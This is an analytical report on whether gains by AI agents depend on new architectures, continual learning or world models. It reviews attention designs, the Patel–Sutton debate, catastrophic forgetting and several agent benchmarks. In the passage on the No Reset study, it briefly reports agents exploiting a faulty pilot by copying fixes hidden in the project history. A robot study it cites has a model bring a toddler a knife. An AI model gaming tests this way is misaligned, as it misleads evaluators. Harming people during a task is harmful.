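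Sparse attention reduces the computation needed for long contexts. Standard attention compares each token with every earlier one, which takes about five billion comparisons for a context of 100,000 tokens. In DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, a small scoring network selects up to 2,048 earlier tokens for each token, and the model applies full attention only to those. This cuts the number of full comparisons to about a twenty-fifth, though the scoring network still examines every earlier token, using little computation for each. DeepSeek reported roughly the same accuracy as the previous version and cut its prices by more than half. Z.AI adopted the mechanism for GLM-5 in 2026.

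Linear attention goes further and replaces the look back at earlier tokens with a running summary of fixed size, which the network updates at each token. The computation per token stays the same however long the context is, but the summary can lose details. Hybrid models therefore keep standard attention in some layers. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next keeps it in one layer out of four.

The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Qwen3-Next beat larger models at long sums, and Moonshot AI reported that its hybrid, Kimi Linear, did better than standard attention after matched training. But MiniMax, which released a hybrid model in January 2025, returned to standard attention for M2 that October after finding that the hybrid was worse at reasoning over several steps. MiniMax's agents kept improving after it dropped the hybrid design, so that design is unlikely to be a necessary cause of the improvement in agents.

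Less is known about the leading closed models. Google describes Gemini 2.5 as a mixture-of-experts transformer. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss is also one, and it alternates full attention with attention to nearby tokens only. OpenAI has not said whether GPT-5 has the same design. Anthropic has published very little about Claude's network. METR, which had confidential information from OpenAI, judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max involved "no risk-critical changes to affordances, architectures or training incentives". OpenAI reviewed and approved that statement before publication, and the statement could be true even if the model had a new attention mechanism that only saved money.

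### Strict and loose readings of "no new architecture"

The claim is false if any change in what the layers compute counts against it, because several developers adopted sparse or hybrid attention while agents were improving. These changes probably also helped indirectly. Cheaper tokens let developers run more and longer rollouts for the same money and let users afford longer thinking, so some of the gain credited to RL may depend on the network being cheaper to run.

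On a looser reading, a new architecture means replacing the transformer or adding a separate network with a different function, such as a world model. The claim then holds for the open models discussed here, which all still use attention and predict the next token. It probably also holds for the closed models of 2024 and 2025, but is less certain for those of late 2026, because an undisclosed change in the network is one possible cause of GPT-6 Astra's large gains without written reasoning.

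On either reading, an explanation based only on scale and RL leaves out the harness. Its files, audits and sub-agents can cut unrepaired errors to about a third on some tasks, and much further on the few that divide as neatly as the Towers of Hanoi.

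## The claim that agents must keep learning after training

A harness can carry notes from one session to the next, but the model's weights stay the same. Supporters of continual learning think fixed weights will keep agents from replacing people in most jobs, no matter how rarely the agents make mistakes on individual steps.

### Patel's argument

Dwarkesh Patel set out the best-known version in June 2025, in an essay on the site of the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). It runs as follows:

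1. People are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements with practice. Raw intelligence matters less.
2. A language model can't do this. Users can rewrite the prompt, but the abilities they get on the first day are the ones they still have six months later.
3. Developers can't fill the gap with more training, because they would have to build a separate RL environment for each small part of each job.
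4. So a model that gets better at tasks in general still won't replace an employee who has learned the job.

Patel drew his evidence from the more than 100 hours he had spent building tools to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and co-write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks. The tasks are all short, so the failures had little to do with errors compounding over a long chain. He also thought written instructions were a poor substitute for practice. He compared them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one notes on what went wrong, which would never teach anyone to play, however good the notes became.

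He concluded that if AI progress stopped there, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would go away. He gave a 50% chance that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

The third step is the most doubtful. Ryan Greenblatt replied beneath the essay that people probably learn on the job by something like RL, noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Models are worse at judging their own results and need more examples, but he thought these were differences of degree and that both were shrinking. He thought simple fine-tuning with a bit of RL would probably solve Patel's podcast problems. In software, agents could not yet match a person given three hours, and he thought this was usually because they were bad agents, not because they couldn't learn on the job.

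The growth in time horizons since then supports Greenblatt's view on software, because agents now complete much longer tasks without changing their weights as they work. Patel's argument is therefore relevant to the forecast, but it isn't an alternative to scaling as an explanation of the rise up to 2026.

### Sutton's stronger version

Patel would presumably accept any mechanism that let a model improve the way an employee does, but Rich Sutton holds that an agent must learn continually during its normal activity. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), he told Patel that an agent that learns from experience acts, sees what happens and adjusts, so it can test everything it knows against the world. A language model, he argued, has learned what people would say, and an unexpected event after training does not change it. Patel objected that a model working on a mathematics problem often notices that an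 approach is failing and tries another. Sutton granted that RL gives models a real goal in mathematics, but said that an agent can compute the consequences of a move there, whereas in the physical world it has to learn them.

Sutton and Khurram Javed also argue that no amount of earlier training could be enough. They call this argument the big world hypothesis and explained it to Sequoia Capital in 2026. In their view, the world contains many other agents and is therefore far more complex than any one of them, so everything an agent knows is a rough approximation. The agent does best if it keeps adjusting that approximation to the part of the world it is in. For an agent that looks after a login system, that part includes one company's old server and whatever its engineers changed last week.

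This is a good reason to think that a long-lived agent must adapt, but it doesn't show that the agent's weights must change. An agent that reads a file about the old server has also adapted. Javed answers that context changes only the model's state, and the model responds to that state in ways it learned earlier. His example is people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they cannot walk, but over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet. Reading a note seems unlikely to have the same effect.

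Neither man had changed his basic position by 2026. Sutton still finds it strange to claim PhD-level expertise for something whose weights never change, while Javed accepts any amount of pretraining as long as learning continues afterwards. Patel, who is closer to the mainstream, expects language models to reach artificial general intelligence first and then build successors along Sutton's lines, according to a transcript of the Dwarkesh Podcast. In his December 2025 essay on the podcast's site, he predicted that developers would release something they called continual learning in 2026, and that it would be real but partial progress. He thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

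### Context, notes and weights

"Learning on the job" can mean a change in the text the model is reading, in files it will read later, or in its weights.

| Where the lesson is | What persists | What is lost | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current context | Everything in the window, word for word | Details at each compaction, and the rest when the session ends | The model processes the history again with every call |
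| Written notes | Whatever someone wrote down, even after a change of model | Whatever nobody wrote down or could put into words | Writing, finding, rereading and correcting the notes |
| Weights | Changed behavior in every later session, with no reminder | Possibly older abilities, and the lesson itself when a new model arrives | Examples, a training run, fresh testing and storage |

As long as the engineer's warning not to restart the old login server is in the context, the agent can follow it after seeing it once. But sending a 100,000-token history with each of 50 calls adds up to five million input tokens, though caching lowers the price. A saved note costs less and remains available after the session ends. However, the note goes out of date when the company replaces the server, and the agent may keep relying on it.

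After a successful weight update, the agent wouldn't need a reminder. The update could also teach it things that are hard to write down, such as a feel for which changes a particular company's reviewers will reject. But customers who want different lessons need different weights. A model with 30 billion weights takes up about 60 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, so separate copies for 1,000 customers would need 60 terabytes. Storing only a small set of changed weights for each customer would take far less space.

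Some companies already update their models' weights after release. Javed gives the example of the coding tool Cursor. As he understands it, the company collects data from many users of its autocomplete model and makes one update from the whole batch. This is continual learning in the strict sense, but every user gets the same updated model. Someone who wants to teach it something about one project has to compete with all the other users for influence over the update.

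### Why a weight update can destroy old knowledge

Cursor needs the large batch because of catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on something new ruins what it learned before. The same weights contribute to many behaviors, so changing them for one behavior affects the others.

A network with two weights can show the problem. Its output is *w*₁ when only the first of two features is present and *w*₁ + *w*₂ when both are. Suppose it has learned to output 2 when both are present, with each weight at 1, and must now learn to output 0 when only the first is present. Training on the new example alone lowers *w*₁ to 0 but leaves *w*₂ unchanged, because the second feature is absent. The new output is then correct, but the old one has fallen from 2 to 1. Training on both examples together finds weights of 0 and 2, which make both outputs correct.

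In a network of any size, a training step moves the weights against the gradient of the loss on the new example, the direction in which that loss rises fastest. If η is the size of the step, the loss on an old example changes by approximately

Δ*L*(old) ≈ −η ∇*L*(old) · ∇*L*(new)

The old loss falls when the two gradients point in similar directions and rises when they conflict. In the two-weight network, they conflict as soon as *w*₁ has moved. A large, varied batch contains examples that pull the weights back towards the older knowledge, but a stream of experience from one job contains few of them. Developers can mix old data into each update, but then every small lesson requires a sizeable training run.

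Sutton says that forgetting is "totally curable". He would give each weight its own step size and have the network learn those sizes. Most would be tiny, so a new example would change only a few weights. Another of his methods, continual backprop, keeps adding units with random weights, because ordinary training gradually removes the initial randomness that helps a network learn new things.

Javed thinks developers couldn't simply apply these methods to an existing model, but would have to train a new one from scratch that learns how to learn along with everything else. He and Sutton hope to combine the methods within a couple of years, but they have not yet done so at the scale of today's language models.

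### Would long contexts and broad training be enough?

The main reply comes from Dario Amodei, who said in his interview with Patel that broad training may be enough if a long context holds the details of the job. *Dario Amodei*, a reader's notes on the interview, mentions contexts of a million tokens. That is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read.

One co-writer of the scenario *AI 2027* replied to Patel's June essay that he expected a cruder route, in which developers would add a fine-tuning run every week, and eventually every day, with a growing share of data from real work. He gave a 50% chance of flexible online learning by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date, because he expected AI to speed up the research.

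The counterargument to Amodei concerns tacit skill. When Patel co-writes an essay with a model, its suggestions for the first four paragraphs are bad. After he rewrites those paragraphs, its suggestions become good, much as Amodei would predict. The model loses this feel for his style when the session ends, and Patel doubts that a summary could preserve it in fields other than software. Even in software, Claude Code would often undo an improvement he and it had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it. He later gave the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel answers that most jobs require many skills specific to one company or situation, and that models have no efficient way to learn them.

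The saxophone comparison probably overstates the difficulty for written work, because a model can already write, while a beginner can't play the saxophone at all. The harness could also save Patel's four rewritten paragraphs instead of a summary and show them to the model next time, since examples often convey taste better than instructions do. This works less well when the relevant experience isn't text, or when there are six months of it.

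In a September 2026 sponsor's message on his podcast, Patel says his team uses an agent with a file of his preferences to suggest edits and clips, which he then reviews. Picking clips was one of the tasks that had led him to his argument. The message is a paid advertisement, and Patel doesn't say in it whether the suggestions improve over time.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argued that if models will soon learn on the job, spending so much on training them to use Excel or a web browser is pointless, and if they won't, artificial general intelligence is not imminent. But training in advance could also teach models a general ability to learn from contexts and notes. Three recent tests provide evidence on whether it does.

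### Twelve hours on one task

*EdgeBench*, from ByteDance, measures how far agents improve within a single long run. On each of its 134 tasks, an agent can run its own tests as often as it likes and can submit its work to a separate judge, which returns a score or a diagnosis based on hidden criteria. The researchers gave five models three 12-hour runs at every task. These are the average best scores so far, out of 100:

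| Model | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 49.8 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 31.0 |

Single runs are full of plateaus and sudden jumps, but the averages follow a smooth curve. If *t* is the time spent, the score is

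*S* = *S*max / (1 + (*t*mid/*t*)^β)

*S*max is the level where the score flattens out, *t*mid is the time when the agent reaches half that level, and β sets the steepness. Curves fitted to the first six and a half hours predicted the remaining scores to within about one point.

The paper derives this formula by treating a task as a web of linked parts, where solving one part helps with the parts linked to it. Progress is then proportional both to what the agent has already worked out and to what remains. The formula uses the logarithm of time because the paper assumes that each further level of difficulty multiplies the search required. Other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, so the close fit only weakly supports the theory.

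A best score can also rise by luck, since a longer run gives more chances to find a good result. To check this, the researchers ran Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks for 12 hours each, either in one continuous run or in six separate two-hour attempts, and kept the best result. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the separate attempts 36.1, so the agent benefits from accumulated experience.

In one run, an agent using GPT-5.5 tried to reproduce a published analysis of gravitational waves. Only 27 of its 224 submissions noticeably raised its best score. The feedback showed that its estimates of the source's motion were the main weakness, and after an hour of work on the source's mass, the score for that component had risen from 64 to 89.

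Newer models also improve faster. On 18 tasks where models made similar first attempts, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) gained roughly eight times as much over two hours as GPT-5-Codex (September 2025). Later models turned a larger share of their submissions into improvements, so the trend isn't explained by their submitting more often.

These results favor Amodei's side. Every agent had fixed weights, yet all of them learned from feedback for hours, and better models learned more. But the curves flatten. Fitting the formula to Opus 4.8's scores gives a ceiling of about 54 or 55, and running the model for 24 hours instead of 12 would add less than two points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ceiling is roughly 34. *EdgeBench* doesn't report how a person would progress on the same tasks, but Patel's good employee is still improving after months. The tasks also give rich feedback, which Patel says many jobs lack, and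 agents didn't have to use what they learned on one task in the next.

### Forty tasks without a reset

*No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when an agent does one task after another in the same session. It uses tasks from two existing benchmarks with their original scoring. In GAIA2, an assistant handles email, contacts and a calendar on a simulated phone, with up to 20 tasks in a row. In SWE-Bench Pro, an agent fixes up to 40 faults in one software project. The agent keeps its conversation and its own files throughout, and the researchers compared each task with the same task in a fresh session.

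A person who had just fixed 20 faults in a project would probably do better on the next 20. The agents got quicker, writing 20% to 60% fewer tokens, but they didn't become more accurate. On average, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed within two percentage points of their results in fresh sessions, while DeepSeek v4 Pro dropped 5.9 points. The agents also became less consistent. GPT-5.4's average on SWE-Bench Pro barely changed, but the share of tasks it solved in all three runs fell by 7.6 points.

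The agents caused part of the trouble by reusing their own shortcuts. One wrote a script that stopped after fetching 130 contacts, and later tasks used the script without checking whether there were more. Runs whose scripts had fixed limits like this succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked that they had fetched everything. In a faulty pilot version of SWE-Bench Pro, agents discovered that the correct repairs were hidden in the project's history, and by the third task they were solving everything. Agents can clearly learn from earlier tasks, but they sometimes learn unwanted behavior.

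Longer contexts did not help here. When Froger and colleagues enlarged the window from 200,000 to a million tokens, Opus 4.6 scored 7.1 points below its result in fresh sessions on SWE-Bench Pro, and DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 15.1 points below. In *EdgeBench*, the same enlargement raised the score of Opus 4.8 by 4.4 points after 12 hours. The models and tasks differ, but a likely reason for the different results is that the whole history of an *EdgeBench* run concerns the task at hand, while most of a 40-task session is about other tasks. For Amodei's reply to hold, models must be able to ignore what is irrelevant in a million tokens as well as read them.

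The researchers then tried to train that ability. They took Muse Glimmer-30B, a model with 30 billion weights, and started each rollout from a saved session of about 100,000 tokens, complete with earlier failures. The model went on to do six more tasks. Its reward for each task gave 85% of the weight to the result of that task and 15% to the average result of the later ones, so that a careless shortcut could cost it something. The training tasks all resembled GAIA2 and included no software work. These are the results on SWE-Bench Pro:

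| Training | Fresh sessions | One long session | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 45.8% | 25.6% | −20.2 |
| RL on single tasks | 46.3% | 24.4% | −21.9 |
| RL on single tasks after a long session | 47.6% | 41.3% | −6.3 |
| RL on six-task sequences, no earlier session | 47.6% | 36.9% | −10.7 |
| RL on six-task sequences after a long session | 48.0% | 42.0% | −6.0 |

Most of the improvement came from practice with a long history. Training on sequences added little accuracy but cut token use by 21% to 41%. The agent also kept testing its work, running tests 2.7 times per task in the long session, compared with about 1.1 before.

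This is good evidence for the scaling explanation in a broad sense. RL before deployment, on the same network, removed most of a weakness that looks like a failure to handle experience, and the benefit carried over to software. More of the usual RL on isolated tasks would not have achieved this. The difference is still negative in every row, though. The agent's past experience harms it less than before, but the agent is still far from benefiting from that experience as Patel's employee does.

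The tasks may be partly responsible, since none of them depended on an earlier one. On MemoryArena, a benchmark whose tasks do depend on earlier ones, the same training raised success on formal physics problems from 35% to 55%. Froger and colleagues trained only one fairly small model, so larger models may respond differently.

### A football season

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on football betting, where the world keeps changing while they work. It gave agents decades of past data and had them bet through the 120 matchdays of the 2023–24 season. New results and player statistics arrived after every matchday, so an agent could refit its forecasting model or change its strategy. Five models each played the season five times. On average, GPT-5.4 lost 7.9% of its money, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 11.2% and Kimi K2.5 lost 89.6%. Only three of the 25 runs made a profit.

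Runs that kept updating their models lost 11.1% on average, while runs that never did lost 70.0%. It isn't clear how common this failure to update was. Grady and colleagues write that most runs never refitted their models, but they count only seven such failures.

Some agents noticed a problem but drew too narrow a lesson from it. One saw that it had no Premier League data on Luton, which had just been promoted, and wrote a rule to skip the club's matches, but it kept betting freely on the two other promoted clubs. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for deciding how much to stake but never managed to use it, and eventually bet 98% of its remaining money on one match by accident.

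KellyBench gives less support than it seems to for the claim that agents must keep learning after training. Its agents mostly failed to benefit from months of simulated experience, but fixed weights were not the cause. An agent can refit a forecasting model by running a command, and one GPT-5.4 agent sensibly cut its stakes to pennies once it saw that it couldn't beat the market. The runs that adapted fully include two by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4, the two models that lost least, so adaptation may partly be a sign of a stronger model. Opus 4.6's returns improved when the researchers gave it the criteria experts had used to judge the strategies, which suggests that part of what it lacked was knowledge a prompt could supply.

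The test is also very hard. The bookmakers' margin was about 5.3%, so random bets would lose around 5% of the money staked, and even a perfectly adaptive agent might have lost money. Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, has a newer test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which AIs invent businesses and run them in the real world. Eight of the businesses listed in December 2026 had lost between $18 and $503 each. Many new businesses lose money at first, so these losses don't yet show whether the agents can learn from them.

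## The claim that agents need a world model

An agent whose weights never change can still act well in a new situation if it can predict what its actions will do. LeCun and other supporters of world models think language models lack this ability, or have too little of it for long tasks.

A world model takes the current state *s* and a possible action *a*, and gives the probability of each state *s*′ that might follow:

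*P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*)

Some researchers also use "world model" to mean a representation of only the current state, such as where the pieces stand on a chessboard. Planning requires a model that can also predict what would happen if the agent moved a piece.

### Two ways to choose an action

Suppose the login agent has changed a setting that takes effect only after a restart. It can restart the service immediately, which works 70% of the time and otherwise locks users out. Or it can first move the users to a backup server, which works 95% of the time, and then restart, which now works 98% of the time.

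An agent that chooses directly has learned which action usually fits each situation. If it restarted immediately in most of its successful training rollouts, it will probably do so again. An agent that plans with a world model compares both sequences before acting and calculates that moving the users first succeeds 0.95 × 0.98, or 93%, of the time.

Planning helps most when something changes. If the backup server is overloaded and accepts the users only 40% of the time, the longer plan succeeds 39% of the time, and the planner switches to an immediate restart as soon as it has the new figure. The direct agent makes that switch only if it learned in training what an overloaded backup server means. The planner can also use the same predictions for a different goal, such as shutting the service down for good.

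But planning takes a lot of computation. Ten possible actions at each of 20 steps make 10²⁰ sequences, so a planner can examine only a tiny share of them. Its predictions can also be wrong, and LeCun's formula for compounding errors applies to them too. Planners limit the effect of these errors by carrying out only the first action, observing the result and planning again.

### LeCun's separate predictor

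LeCun wants the world model to be a network of its own that learns largely from video. He argues that predicting every pixel wastes effort on things nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. His joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts an abstract representation instead, a list of numbers that an encoder network computes from an image or a stretch of video. If Enc is the encoder, *F* the predictor and *o*ₜ what the camera sees at time *t*, training reduces the distance

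‖*F*(Enc(*o*ₜ), *a*ₜ) − Enc(*o*ₜ₊₁)‖

The encoder can then leave out whatever is unpredictable. It could also reduce the distance to zero by giving every image the same useless representation. Developers can prevent this collapse in several ways, such as by computing the target with a slowly updated copy of the encoder.

The best-known test is V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, when LeCun still worked there. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), it learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting the representations of hidden regions. It then identified the type of movement in short clips 77.3% of the time. This first stage of training involved no actions, so the network was not yet a world model in the strict sense. The researchers added actions in a second stage, which used fewer than 62 hours of robot video.

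To plan, V-JEPA 2 encodes the current camera image and an image of the goal. It samples many short sequences of arm movements, predicts the representation each would lead to, and keeps the sequences that end closest to the goal. After a few rounds of sampling near the best ones, the robot makes the first movement and the search starts again. This worked on real robot arms without rewards or training on the task. Meta reported success rates of 65% to 80% at picking up unfamiliar objects and placing them elsewhere.

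For those tasks, however, the researchers also supplied images of the intermediate goals, so people did the long-range planning. LeCun proposes a hierarchy in which higher levels predict further ahead in less detail, but V-JEPA 2 has only one level. LeJEPA, which he and Randall Balestriero released in November 2025, replaced the usual safeguards against collapse with a penalty that keeps the representations spread out evenly. This simplifies training, but LeJEPA's published tests were mainly of image recognition. None of these results involves a task nearly as long as the software tasks that language models now complete.

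### Does the world model have to be separate?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that a sufficiently capable agent must contain knowledge of what its actions lead to, though it might not need a separate network to hold that knowledge.

The agent receives a goal, which can be a sequence of sub-goals whose number is the goal's depth, *n*. A goal can also offer a choice, such as either repairing a machine or finding an engineer and reporting the fault. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, a guarantee known as a regret bound. The environment must have a finite number of states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another, and its rules must stay the same.

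Under these assumptions, anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can work out an estimate *P̂* of each transition probability *P*. The error is at most

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof estimates a probability from the agent's choices between two goals. Suppose an agent must restart a service 100 times from the same state, and can choose as its goal either that at most *k* restarts work or that more than *k* do. Its first action reveals its choice. As *k* increases, a good agent switches from "more than *k*" to "at most *k*". If restarts work 70% of the time, it switches near *k* = 70. An agent whose choices didn't reflect that probability would often choose the less likely goal and break the guarantee. More restarts make the estimate more precise.

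For an action that works 70% of the time, the formula gives these maximum errors, in percentage points:

| Depth of goals | As good as the best agent (δ = 0) | Half as likely to succeed (δ = 0.5) | A tenth as likely to succeed (δ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 20 | 29 | 65 |
| 101 | 6.5 | 9.2 | 20 |
| 1,001 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 6.5 |

Even an agent that usually fails must therefore contain a good model if the guarantee covers long enough goals. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about the transition probabilities can be recovered from an agent that is only good at reaching the next state. An agent can also have a poor estimate of how likely rare events are. If an action crashes the server 1% of the time, even a perfect agent at depth 101 could have an estimate that is off by 1.4 percentage points, which is more than the probability itself.

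The theorem holds for any architecture and training method, so it covers a transformer trained with RL as well as a JEPA planner. It shows that the agent's choices contain the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. Richens and colleagues take the result as encouragement to build explicit world models, since an agent has to learn one anyway and an explicit one is easier to plan with and inspect. A supporter of scaling could equally conclude that enough training on long tasks will produce the world model without anyone designing it.

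Today's agents don't strictly meet the assumptions. GPT-5 failed some of METR's tasks on every attempt, and an agent that always fails at some achievable goals has a δ of 1, which makes the bound meaningless. Richens and colleagues tested this case in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, yet the recovered model had a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to reach deeper goals. This suggests that good average performance may be enough to recover an accurate model. But the result may not carry over to a company's login system, which has far more than 20 states, most of which the agent can't see.

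### Implicit models, coherent and otherwise

Researchers have found world models, or parts of them, inside networks that nobody designed to have them. In the standard example, from 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. They could read the state of the board from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity to represent a different board, its predictions changed to match. In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues found something closer to planning in an agent trained by RL to push boxes around a maze, though the agent had no separate component for predicting the results of its actions. Its network represented where it would move the boxes later, and changing those representations changed what it did.

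Good predictions don't guarantee a good world model, though. Keyon Vafa and colleagues showed this in 2024 with transformers trained on directions for Manhattan taxi rides. The transformers almost always proposed a legal next turn and usually found a valid route. But the street map implied by their answers contained impossible streets, some passing over others. When the researchers forced detours at about 1% of turns, one network's success rate fell from nearly 100% to about two-thirds. A network trained on random journeys handled detours much better than those trained on efficient routes.

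Scoring single steps can miss such faults because they seldom show up on the usual route. A long task will eventually include a detour, and an incoherent world model could then cause a failure that looks like bad luck at one step. The result for random journeys is more encouraging for RL, which trains a model on the consequences of its own wrong turns.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in 2025. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately, then trained it further to predict the forces on them. The predicted forces didn't follow Newton's law of gravity, and the formula that best described them changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The network had apparently learned shortcuts for predicting orbits. These were small models trained on narrow data, so the results show that a transformer can fail in this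 way, but not how often the leading language models do.

### Games without instructions

Unfamiliar environments are a harder test for a large model, because it can't rely on transitions it memorized in training. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of puzzle games with no instructions. The agent sees a 64 × 64 grid of colored cells and a list of legal actions, and has to discover the objects, the rules and even the goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The score compares the number of actions the agent takes with a human baseline, and 100% means the agent completed every level in no more actions than the baseline.

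The best model scored 0.51% on ARC-AGI-3 at launch. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 replays from two models that scored below 0.5%, and named one common failure "True Local Effect, False World Model". A model could correctly identify what an action did but still misunderstand the game, much like the taxi networks. At that point, the benchmark results looked like good evidence for LeCun's position.

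Scores then rose to 7.78% with GPT-5.6 Sol in early July and 30.2% with Claude Opus 5 two weeks later. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning, and that the model translated some tasks into algebra. By the end of November, several models had scores close to 100% on ARC Prize's leaderboard. The standard-harness figures for the last three models below are from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

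| Model | Standard harness | Highest official score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.46% |

In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. A second harness, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that with this adapter Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could solve the games.

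Astra's notes contained what ARC Prize calls "compact symbolic world models". They recorded where objects were, what each control did and which changes to make in which order, in a shorthand that the model invented for the game. So the agent used a world model, and part of it was readable text. The results give no evidence of a separate JEPA-style predictor, though Astra's network may have changed in an undisclosed way.

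Not every recent language model can do this. Inkling 2 Small, released in November, solved 81.7% of the fixed puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the benchmark, but scored 2.55% on the games in ARC-AGI-3. The games are also a limited stand-in for real work because their rules are deterministic and their goals are closed, so a model can write down the mechanics once and rely on them. The behavior of a company's customers or its old login server is harder to reduce to a few lines of algebra.

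### The same models with an explicit world model

Before the leading models could do well on these games unaided, several teams added a world model through the harness. Schema, which Zeng and colleagues released in July, has the language model decide what the objects in a game are and write its rules as a program. The harness tests the program against everything that has happened so far, and the model plans inside it. Their weights unchanged, the models improved enormously:

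| Setup, on the public games | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol alone | 13.33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Schema | 95.35% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with Schema | 98.98% |

This is the best case for making a world model explicit, but the comparison changes several things at once. When a game scores below 80, Schema reruns it with a stronger model or setting and keeps the better result. It also changes how the agent stores its history and revises its plans. So Zeng and colleagues don't show how much of the gain came from the program that predicts the game.

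Memory alone explains much of the improvement. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that scores tripled when its engineers let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and compact its history, with no added world model. If the tripling applied to the 13.33% above, the score would be about 40%, still far below Schema's. Alexis Fox and co-authors, who won ARC Prize's 2026 competition for research papers, gave a model its complete history and let it search that history with code, according to Faisal.

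Thinking effort mattered much less once the agent could keep its reasoning. In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score varied from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the effort setting. With the provider adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even when effort was set to "none". Perhaps the agent in the standard harness uses much of its thinking to rebuild an understanding of the game that the adapter would have preserved.

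Some newer agents build an explicit world model when they need it. Tycho, an entry on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, can have a separate builder write an executable world model, and scored 100% on the public demonstration games. When Astra could run code, it wrote game simulators and search programs. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate solvers for the maze, combat and moving patrols, and a script that compared its predictions with what happened.

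A program like this is separate from the language model's weights, but the model wrote it in an afternoon for one game. LeCun proposes a trained network that would serve for many tasks. Schema's success supports the use of explicit prediction and planning, and it suggests that a transformer can supply both on tasks whose rules a program can express.

### Controlling a robot

Physical control should be much harder for a language model. Few people have written down how far a wet plate slips when a hand closes on it, and it is difficult to write a program that predicts how a shirt will fold. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested this with a simulated humanoid that has 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. A model practiced each of ten tasks for five episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the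 task in ten new scenes.

| Model | Successful episodes out of 100 | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 | 53.7 |

Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. Every model that Artificial Analysis tested walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. But across 90 episodes of loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. The models did best when they could work out an answer and then press or slide something rigid, and worst when they had to grasp awkward objects.

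RoboColiseum, a simulated robot benchmark, shows a similar divide. The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 reports in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* that the benchmark compared four general models with policies trained specifically for robots. The general models were far better at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a specialized policy at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognized a cooking pot but gripped it badly, then lifted it without trouble once the prompt told it to hold the handles.

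That failure looks like a lack of knowledge about what a grip will do, which a world model should provide. But a few words fixed it, so the network may have contained part of that knowledge without it affecting which action the agent chose. Memory also mattered. The agent put blocks into a box in all four layouts tested when it had access to its history, but in only two when it didn't. In the other two, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same failed attempt to place it.

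A model may also understand a situation less well when controlling a robot than when responding in text. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested Claude models on the same everyday situations in text and in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in text, but often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenes to provoke failures, so this rate doesn't apply to ordinary use.

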